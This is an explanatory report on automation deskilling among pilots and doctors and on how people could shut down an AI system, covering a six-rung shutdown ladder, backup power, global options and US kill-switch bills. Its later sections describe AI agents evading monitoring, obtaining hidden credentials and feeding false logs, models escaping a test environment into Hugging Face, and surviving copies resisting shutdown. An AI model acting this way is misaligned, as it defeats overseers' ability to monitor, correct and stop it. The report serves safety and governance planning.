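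Htin (2026), in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*, reports that from 29 September 2026 the US regulator no longer lets one person fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two pilots. The exemption was 40 years old and covered roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026) in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. The German article *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to widespread breaches of the operating conditions and fatal accidents. The case is weak evidence of how a modern airliner would do with one pilot, but it shows that a smaller crew can be normal for decades before a regulator reverses the change.

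European cockpits are likely to get more software whether or not crews get smaller. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards specific requirements for such systems.

### Why automation makes the remaining job harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about chemical plants and similar industries. She argued that engineers automate a process because they regard people as slow and unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator has to do the remaining tasks, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

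Taking over from an automated system requires physical skill. A practised operator makes a small correction and waits for the process to settle, whereas someone out of practice overshoots, corrects the overshoot and may make the process oscillate. Because the process normally runs automatically, even an operator who was once very good is out of practice. The operator also needs to be more skilled than average, because people usually take over when something has already gone wrong.

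Taking over manually also requires knowledge. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn whether they understand a process correctly by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge mentions operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone called to the controls by an alarm has no time to do.

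Watching the machine in the meantime does not solve this. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even well-motivated people can't keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions one at a time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Operators of capable AI systems face the same difficulty.

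Bainbridge also thought that the first generation of automated plants relied on operators who had once run the plants by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience. The international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) have a similar worry. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, an August 2025 paper for the United Nations aviation agency, they argue that junior pilots learn by working beside senior ones for the whole flight, and would learn less if one of the two were asleep for part of it.

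Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the greatest investment in training, because its operators get almost no practice in their normal work.

### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how much manual skill airline pilots had lost. Sixteen volunteers who flew the 747-400 for American carriers, and who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, spent about five hours in a simulator. A co-pilot working with the researchers did the routine jobs the volunteers delegated but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

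The pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skill. They flew some stretches on autopilot and others by hand, either with a flight director, which displays the control movements to make, or with only the basic instruments. During the arrival they were more than 10 knots off their assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases on autopilot and in 7 of 48 on basic instruments, and they went off course only once. They did worse in the hurried climb after an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two manual conditions. Casner and colleagues call the overall result a degree of rustiness. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they practised with all the aids off even sometimes.

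The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. When they had to navigate by radio beacon instead of by computer, nearly all could still tune the equipment, but many lost track of where they were in the procedure. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one of the 16 pilots made none of the errors the researchers were counting.

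The researchers then secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and made instruments fail. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but 5 did not check the other altimeters, and all 5 strayed from their assigned altitude. Next the researchers blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so that every speed display in the cockpit was wrong. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the aircraft warned that it was about to stall, which means its wings would lose their lift. Half of the pilots had the problem under control after at most two warnings, while the other half set off between 4 and 13.

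Keeping track of position and spotting a faulty system are close to what navigators and flight engineers used to do. Pilots took over those jobs when they got the machines that now do them.

Casner and colleagues also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that people who follow along while the computer works keep their skills, and that those who use the spare time to think about something else lose them. The data fit this explanation, but less able pilots may find it harder to concentrate in the first place. The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and nobody had tested these 16 earlier in their careers, so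 it can't show how much of the weakness automation caused.

In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues build on, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did follow people over time. They trained pilots to fly on instruments, had them stop flying altogether, and tested them four months later. The pilots had lost little manual skill, but their grasp of procedures had deteriorated significantly.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach on basic instruments, with no autopilot or flight director. They compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who may make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

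The size of the difference is easier to see in an earlier experiment with 57 pilots by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. It compared the extremes:

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
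| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Outside licensing limits | 7 (25.9%) | 2 (6.7%) |

The captains had more than four times the experience and were almost four times as likely to fail. But they were 20 years older on average, flew a much heavier aircraft, and had practiced decision-making more than hand-flying in their latest simulator sessions. There were only nine failures altogether, so chance could easily have changed the ratio. The comparison by fleet and rank in the larger experiment is better evidence that practice matters.

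These results are consistent with the finding that hand-flying skill survives, because a pilot can become less precise long before becoming unable to fly the aircraft. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, while the German experiments measured how precisely pilots tracked a radio beam down to the runway.

### Two accidents

Haslbeck and colleagues cite Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214 as prominent disasters that point to a lack of manual skill. Investigators found problems with manual flying in both, but also many other problems.

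Air France 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, as the rules allowed, and two co-pilots were at the controls. One of them pulled the nose up and kept it too high, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

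The French investigators found that the co-pilots had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They also criticised the equipment. The cockpit did not clearly show that the speed sensors disagreed. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept, and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The flight director may also have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. Earlier incidents with the sensors had not led to a remedy in time. Either better hand-flying or sensors that resisted ice might have saved the flight.

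Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, hit a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and 3 of the 307 people on board died. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye on a clear day. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying, a captain still training on the 777, chose an autopilot setting that began a climb. His correction stopped the automatic throttle from holding the speed, and nobody noticed until the aircraft was far too slow.

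The American investigators blamed the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of the speed and their delay in abandoning the landing. They also found that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not explained the automatic throttle well enough, that the captain had too little training in visual approaches, and that the crew were tired. They recommended that Asiana encourage more flying by hand. NASA slides cite the accident as an example of a crew that lost awareness of what the aircraft was doing.

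This kind of confusion differs from lost skill. In 1994 the first officer of a China Airlines A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew then engaged the autopilot without realising that it was adjusting the tail to push the nose up. The aircraft stalled and crashed. More hand-flying practice might not have helped a crew who did not know what the autopilot was doing, but switching it off earlier might have helped.

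### Does practice work?

The FAA advised airlines in January 2013 to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions are suitable, and EASA gave similar advice a few months later. Since 2019 the FAA has required American airline pilots to practise full-stall recovery in a simulator.

The studies of recent flying suggest that such practice should help, although they compare different pilots and do not track what happens when an airline changes its policy. The kind of practice also seems to matter. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this probably does too little to maintain a pilot's ability to read the instruments, because the flight director already shows the pilot what to do. A power station operator who carries out the software's recommendations by hand would get similarly limited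 practice.

Training for failures has a similar weakness. In the experiment, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument failures at their airline did no better than the others. With only 16 pilots, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines drill pilots on a few familiar failures, which does not teach them to handle others. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots simulator training on aircraft with control problems, and made the exercises varied and unpredictable for half of them. When a new problem later came as a surprise, this group was better at applying what it had learned. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was small and the test came soon after the training.

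Nobody has shown that any of this has reduced accidents, which would be difficult to show because fatal airline accidents are so rare.

### Automation still made flying safer

Pilots lost manual skill, but flying also became much safer while airlines removed the flight engineer and automated most of the flying. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell by a factor of 39, from one death per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

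Automation is only one reason flying became safer. Engines became more reliable, airlines taught crews to challenge one another, and investigators passed on the lessons of each crash. New devices that warn pilots of high ground or other aircraft also prevented many collisions without replacing any crew. Still, any accidents deskilling has caused are few compared with those that better aircraft and procedures have prevented, so it would be hard to argue from this record that airlines should have kept the older cockpits for practice.

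The aviation record is less reassuring about human leverage over AI. It covers flights where the automation nearly always worked and a failure usually affected one aircraft at a time. Planning for the loss of an AI system means considering that every operator in a region may need the old manual skill on the same day, perhaps for weeks. Airlines could ground their aircraft during such a failure, but a water utility could not simply stop supplying water.

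### A test with doctors

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had been using such software performed without it.

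Four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others. Researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). If lost skill caused the entire drop of 6 percentage points, then in about 39 of the 648 patients the doctors would have missed adenomas they would previously have found.

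That is far from certain, because the study was observational and compared different patients before and after. Critics pointed out that the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, still below the rate before AI arrived. The software has generally raised detection in randomised trials, so this lower rate suggests that something else had changed, perhaps the mix of patients.

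The doctors may also have changed their habits without losing any ability. Someone used to seeing a box around each suspicious spot might search the screen less actively without the boxes. This would resemble the wandering attention of Casner's pilots. It could be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill, although patients examined in the meantime would be no better off. Randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then testing all of them without it, would give a much clearer answer.

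### Planning for people who rarely practise

Designers of manual fallbacks should expect operators' thinking skills to fade before their hand skills. A technician who has closed circuit breakers for years will probably still be able to close one. It is less certain that control room staff will know which to close first, what state the network is in, or whether a reading is false. A drill that tests only whether people can operate the equipment would miss the most likely weakness. The drill should remove the software's advice and displays as well as its control, and include a fault the crew have not been told to expect.

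Managers can't rely on staff to judge how well they could work without automation. Haslbeck and colleagues describe a 2008 American study in which pilots rated their hand-flying higher than their later performance in a simulator, which fell below certification standards.

It is harder to say how often people need to practise. The pilots in the 1971 experiment lost much of their procedural skill within four months of stopping, so an annual exercise looks too infrequent for diagnosis and planning. American rules let private pilots go six months without instrument flying before they must requalify, and nearly two years before they lose the right to fly alone in good weather. The intervals differ because the kinds of skill differ, but they are only legal minimums. The long-haul captains had four simulator sessions a year, and a quarter of the captains still fell outside the licensing limits.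 A reasonable first guess for a control room is a short manual session about once a month, with a surprise test to see whether that is enough. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take control briefly on every shift if that was safe, and using a simulator if it was not.

All these figures come from people who had learned the job properly to begin with. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines cut back on basic training. For a control room, this is a reason to teach new staff to run the system by hand before they learn to supervise the AI. The experiments also don't show how well someone who had never worked without the AI would do.

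The experiments also don't cover long emergencies. They last hours, while the Ukrainian power distributors worked under constraints for months. People might regain their old skill after a week of manual work, or exhaustion might cancel the gain. According to MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), the military has struggled for decades to keep soldiers ready for tasks they may never do for real, and is still looking for the cheapest way to maintain those skills. Operators of essential services would have to find their own practice intervals by testing, and test again whenever AI took over another part of the job.

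## Who can physically switch off an AI system?

If staff can run a waterworks by hand, it can keep operating after the AI system that normally runs it is switched off. But the staff still need someone to stop the system, usually a different company in another location.

An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. To run it, someone loads the weights onto specialised chips in a data centre, and the chips calculate an answer to each request. People can interrupt this at four points. The company running the model can use its own software to reject requests, cancel the passwords an AI agent uses, or stop the program. The operator of the data centre, which may be another company, can switch off the servers. Network carriers can cut the building's connections, which leaves the model running but unable to reach anything outside. The electricity company can disconnect the building from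 the grid.

The weights remain on disk after any of these steps, so someone could load them again an hour later. People therefore also need to control who may restart the system.

For a small model on one server, any of the four might be enough. The most capable systems run on many computers at once, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no red button can shut them off. Companies are instead experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents responsible and shut down the resources they need. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

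### The six-rung ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper dated 28 October (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system as a six-rung ladder. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
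| 2 | Disconnect from the network voluntarily, cancel credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on equipment the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compel network companies to disconnect it | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Many private firms must act, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
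| 6 | Disconnect it from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or it has computing capacity abroad |

A deployer is a company that runs a developer's model for its own purposes or for its customers. Credentials are passwords and digital keys. In a colocation data centre, several customers rent space and power for their own servers, so cutting the power to the building shuts down every customer's servers.

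The first four rungs depend on companies that would normally want to help. A developer whose agent was attacking hospitals would have strong commercial reasons to stop it, and could probably do so from an office. But Colgan and colleagues see early signs of trouble on the first two rungs. Testing suggests that AI agents may be able to get around monitoring, and agents have acquired credentials their operators did not know about.

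Officials would consider cutting the power only if the other measures had failed. Those measures could fail because the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is no longer able to act, the system has compromised the developer's monitoring and controls, or people can't agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so Colgan and colleagues warn against treating them as unrelated accidents.

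If each of the six rungs fails one time in five, and the failures are independent, all six fail together in about one in 15,600 emergencies. A 2% chance that one shared cause makes every rung fail, such as false monitoring data that leaves everybody believing nothing is wrong, raises the overall risk to about one in 50. Adding a seventh rung that relied on the same data would hardly change that risk.

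Colgan and colleagues concentrate on a medium-sized emergency because they think officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a disaster that threatened civilisation. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments. The developer's licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The firm does have that control, but it is looking at false logs.

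Such a system may also be hard to locate. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the few that could have trained it. An inspector's list of the country's largest data centres might not include the building where it is running.

### Why cutting the electricity might not work

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough if they had to do it tomorrow. If the companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and cutting power through the grid would be a weak fallback at best. This is an assessment by political scientists and governance researchers, and no court has tested it. It covers only American authorities and only AI systems that could not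 quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere.

The engineering obstacle is backup power. Data centres are built to survive a blackout. Batteries take the load at once, and generators start within seconds or minutes. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In northern Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centres in the world, a transmission line fault in Ashburn in July 2026 prompted data centres there to switch to backup power, and grid demand fell by more than 3 gigawatts almost instantly, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026).

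A data centre running on backup diesel generators will stop if nobody delivers more fuel, which gives people some leverage. At 100 megawatts, it burns roughly 27,000 litres an hour, close to a full road tanker. But a site with two days of fuel in storage could keep running for that long, which is a long time if an AI agent is breaking into hospital computer systems.

Some new sites won't depend on the grid or on deliveries by road. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines because the grid cannot supply new sites soon enough. It also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that if data centres kept expanding at the current rate without drawing more from the grid, up to 58% of their power would have to come from alternative sources. A plan to shut down a site like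 this could not rely on the electricity utility, though the gas supplier may be able to cut its power.

Cutting power to many data centres at once could also harm other electricity users. When data centres in Fairfax County, Virginia, all switched to their generators together, the grid operator and the local utility had to scramble to prevent widespread blackouts (Quartz, 2026). Generators on a grid have to match demand constantly, and a sudden drop in demand of several gigawatts upsets that balance much as the loss of several power stations would. Engineers would therefore want to disconnect a large group of data centres in stages, which takes longer.

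American officials already use emergency powers to move data centres off the grid, but they expect the computers to keep running on backup power. During a winter storm in early 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorised the grid operators of the mid-Atlantic region and Texas, and the utility Duke Energy, to tell data centres to start their backup generators. The goal was to leave enough electricity for other customers (Fortune, *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm*, 2026). Another order in October allowed a distributor to direct large customers to backup power if necessary (Combs, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026).

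Emergency orders of this kind usually rest on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Department of Energy require companies to connect facilities and to generate and deliver electricity. Using it to withhold electricity from one customer because of what its computers are doing would stretch a law that Congress wrote for shortages. The law on networks is no better suited, since the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one.

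A court could act sooner than either statute suggests. American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if the harm would be immediate and irreparable. Somebody would still have to find the building, identify who controls it, and persuade a judge that a legal claim exists. Cutting the power is easier for the operator than for the utility, because many data halls have an emergency control, meant to keep firefighters safe, that disconnects the batteries as well as the grid. Preparing for rung 4, by settling the operator's duties and contact details beforehand, makes more sense than relying on rung 6.

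### Stopping copies around the world

If a system is already running in many countries, no single operator or court can stop it. *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article in Vox, concludes that stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down all or much of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines three drastic options: electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools.

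A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces damaging currents in cables and electronics across a wide area. In 1962, a 1.4-megaton US test called Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, put out streetlights in Hawaii about 1,400 kilometres away and also damaged satellites. To stop an AI system spread around the world this way, governments would have to explode weapons above many countries, presumably with the consent of the other nuclear powers, which might otherwise mistake the launches for an attack. The pulses would hit hospitals, water pumps and the power grid as well as data centres. Their strength would vary from place to place, and some computers sit inside metal enclosures that would protect them, so governments could do all this damage without knowing whether they had shut the system down.

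A global internet shutdown would do less physical harm but need more cooperation. The internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks, and no central office can turn it off. The closest precedent is Egypt's national shutdown in January 2011, when the government ordered internet providers to disconnect during mass protests. Most of the country's networks went offline within an hour, though one provider, Noor, stayed online for several more days. The shutdown lasted five days, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost at $90 million or more. Egypt's government only had to give orders to a handful of companies it could coerce. A global shutdown would need nearly every government to do the same at about the same time, and payments, logistics and telephone calls would fail along with the target. Disconnected computers would also keep running, so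 people would have to inspect them before reconnecting them.

The people doing the repairs would also lose their network. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook from the internet for about six hours. Its engineers could not use their normal remote tools, so the company had to send people into its data centres to restart the equipment.

Specialised AI tools could in principle search for copies of the rogue system and disable them, or occupy the computing capacity it needs. They would have to recognise the target reliably, reach machines belonging to millions of owners, and remain under control themselves. Something similar happened on a small scale in August 2003, when a worm called Welchia spread across the internet, deleted an earlier worm called Blaster and tried to install the missing security update. It generated so much traffic that it congested networks,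 including the US Navy's. Welchia and its target were both simple programs, whereas a tool that could defeat a capable AI system would itself be a capable AI system with permission to enter other people's computers.

Vermeer concludes from a preliminary analysis that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, especially since each works only under strict assumptions. Action by a single country at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient, so governments would have to plan together before a crisis. He puts most weight on preventing such a situation, but also calls for research into further options.

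The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes another exercise with a similar result. In this role-playing exercise in Washington, an AI system went openly rogue and the players unplugged the servers internationally. They took a few months to lock everything down, by which time a copy was hidden on a few computers, and at the end they largely agreed that they had lost. The exercise illustrates how little a late shutdown achieves, but its result reflects the players' own judgement of what such a system could do, so it isn't independent evidence that a surviving copy would win.

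### Deciding before anyone knows the cause

Officials would also have to work out whether an AI system was responsible. RAND tested this in Robot Insurgency, a series of exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND ran the scenario four times with different participants. In each two-hour session, players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president.

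In the first half, the country was under a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. In the second, set about a week later, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through digital infrastructure around the world for no known reason. The agents also controlled some physical systems, including robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

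Players who suspected China wanted very different responses from those who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI system, and these responses were incompatible. A government that retaliated against another state over an attack by an AI system might start a war and lose the partner it needed for a coordinated shutdown. Players therefore wanted to be able to analyse AI systems and trace attacks quickly. They noted that most of the people who could do this work for private companies, and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks.

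Participants also wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, along with a detailed plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. According to Smith and colleagues, participants thought that the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the capabilities for it. Many said that if a rogue AI system had caused the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the system had already spread so far.

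The players reached that last judgement largely because, in RAND's scenario, the agents had spread everywhere before the second half began. Their disagreement over attribution is the more useful finding, because the scenario did not dictate how they would respond to each suspect. It also matters for any law that lets officials order a shutdown only after they have decided that an AI system is out of control, a conclusion that took a week to reach in the scenario.

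### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would give the federal government such a power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would amend the Homeland Security Act to require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems.

Two days earlier, the AI developer OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped the restrictions of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Agency described the disclosure as the bill's immediate catalyst in a detailed July account. The sponsors had evidently been working on the idea before the disclosure, since a draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July.

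The bill would cover a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

Covered companies would have to be able to:

- stop a model from processing new requests;
- end or restrict users' access, and block suspicious accounts;
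- reduce the computing power available to the system;
- disable individual capabilities;
- shut the model down completely.

The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its capabilities or actions from monitoring, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. They would also include unintended conduct by an AI system that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

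An order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The department might first tell a company to limit access or disable one capability, and order a full shutdown only if the situation required it. It could also require the developer to move services that depended on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. This would help keep those services running, but the replacement might have the same fault. The company would carry out the order itself, and the department would get no direct access to its servers. The company would then have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where possible and confirm what it had done. Officials could check this through audits, operational data or on-site inspections.

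A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and could later go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the restrictions would stay in force during the secretary's review. Breaking the general requirements could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The larger fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company earning the minimum $500 million a year from its system. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would take in more each day than the larger fine, so the fine alone might not make it comply.

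The bill would do most for rungs 2 and 3, where the company running the model is known and able to act. It would probably not reach the case Colgan and colleagues describe. The mid-sized firm in their example is unlikely to earn $500 million from its agent, and the developer might well meet that threshold but has no control over the firm's copy. It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the breach at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its faults. The breach began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

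In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Otherwise he would have to start again in the next Congress, which Democrats would control. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for mandatory kill switches in both parties, but the law firm considers the timing of any AI law uncertain while a Republican is president. Donald Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry and prefers companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026).

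### Leaving the switch to companies, or giving it to a state

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the model's developer decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the subject first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

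Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a new power over companies, but it does not address the first of the four failures that Colgan and colleagues list, a developer that can stop the system but is unwilling to.

California's proposal goes further than either federal bill. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it in November 2026, based on a state report on AI safety that the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan describes. The developer would have first responsibility for containing a fault. The state would intervene only if there was a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the company could not or would not act. The state's orders would be binding and would stay in force during any court appeal.

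Companies would also have to work with their cloud providers to prepare procedures for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would regularly test these procedures and check whether a model could resist being shut down or copy itself to other servers. Of these measures, the tests are the most likely to reveal that a shutdown procedure doesn't work in practice, just as a timed drill is a better check on manual operation than a written plan.

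California's proposal would also require faster reports. The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident, and California's existing rules allow the same time for a serious safety incident. The proposal would shorten the state's deadline to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. In the example from Colgan and colleagues, an agent could gain access to many more organisations during a 15-day wait. The state would also make companies disclose how much computing power they use for automated AI research, and could restrict it if the risk was catastrophic.

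These are still recommendations, but Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with the legislature to turn them into law.

### Objections to a legal power

Klaassen and Frazier, contributors to the legal publication Lawfare, argued in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers the first question and partly answers the others, but its triggers leave a lot to judgement. For example, AI systems quite often do things their developers never intended, most of which are harmless.

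False alarms could therefore be common. Suppose companies examine 10,000 suspicious episodes a year, 10 of which are real losses of control, and misjudge only 1% of the harmless ones. They would raise about 100 false alarms, roughly ten for every real case. If each led to a complete shutdown, customers would suffer repeated outages and officials would soon stop believing the warnings. The bill addresses this through its proportionality requirement and the backup services. Officials who can start by disabling one capability risk less if they are wrong, which may affect when they are willing to act.

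Rand Paul worries about how much such a law would cover, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu and Moran's thresholds would exclude most such software, but a prescription tool built on a covered model would still stop working if the government suspended the model and nobody had prepared a replacement.

A government might also use the power against a company it disliked, or threaten to. Under H.R. 9917, one cabinet member decides after consulting two other officials, and the president appoints all three. The company has to obey before any judge has looked at the evidence. The sponsors' safeguards are the list of triggers, the proportionality rule, later court review and letting the company operate the controls itself. A stronger safeguard would be to let an order lapse after a few days unless a judge confirmed it. The government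 could still act quickly, but the decision would not stay with one office for long.

The headline of a Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), claims that the switch itself would cause disaster. A switch could certainly do harm if hospitals and utilities relied on a single model, because someone who stole the ability to switch it off could disrupt all of them at once. H.R. 9917 reduces this danger by leaving each company in charge of its own switch instead of connecting them all to a government office, though each company then has to protect a very attractive target.

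Another objection is that a legal minimum tends to become the most that companies do. A developer could comply by installing a switch that works in ordinary conditions, and have no reason to pay for testing it against a system that resists. The danger is greater if federal law also prevents states from requiring more. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas such as third-party audits and incident reporting. Lieu told reporters in November that he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, so he evidently doesn't consider the switch sufficient.

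Supporters argue that waiting is riskier. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, stresses that the requirement would apply only to developers of the most powerful systems. Lieu argues that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, and that the government needs clear authority before a system goes wrong. A later article on his website, *AI models are escaping their cages*, cites a statement in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies asked the government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development.

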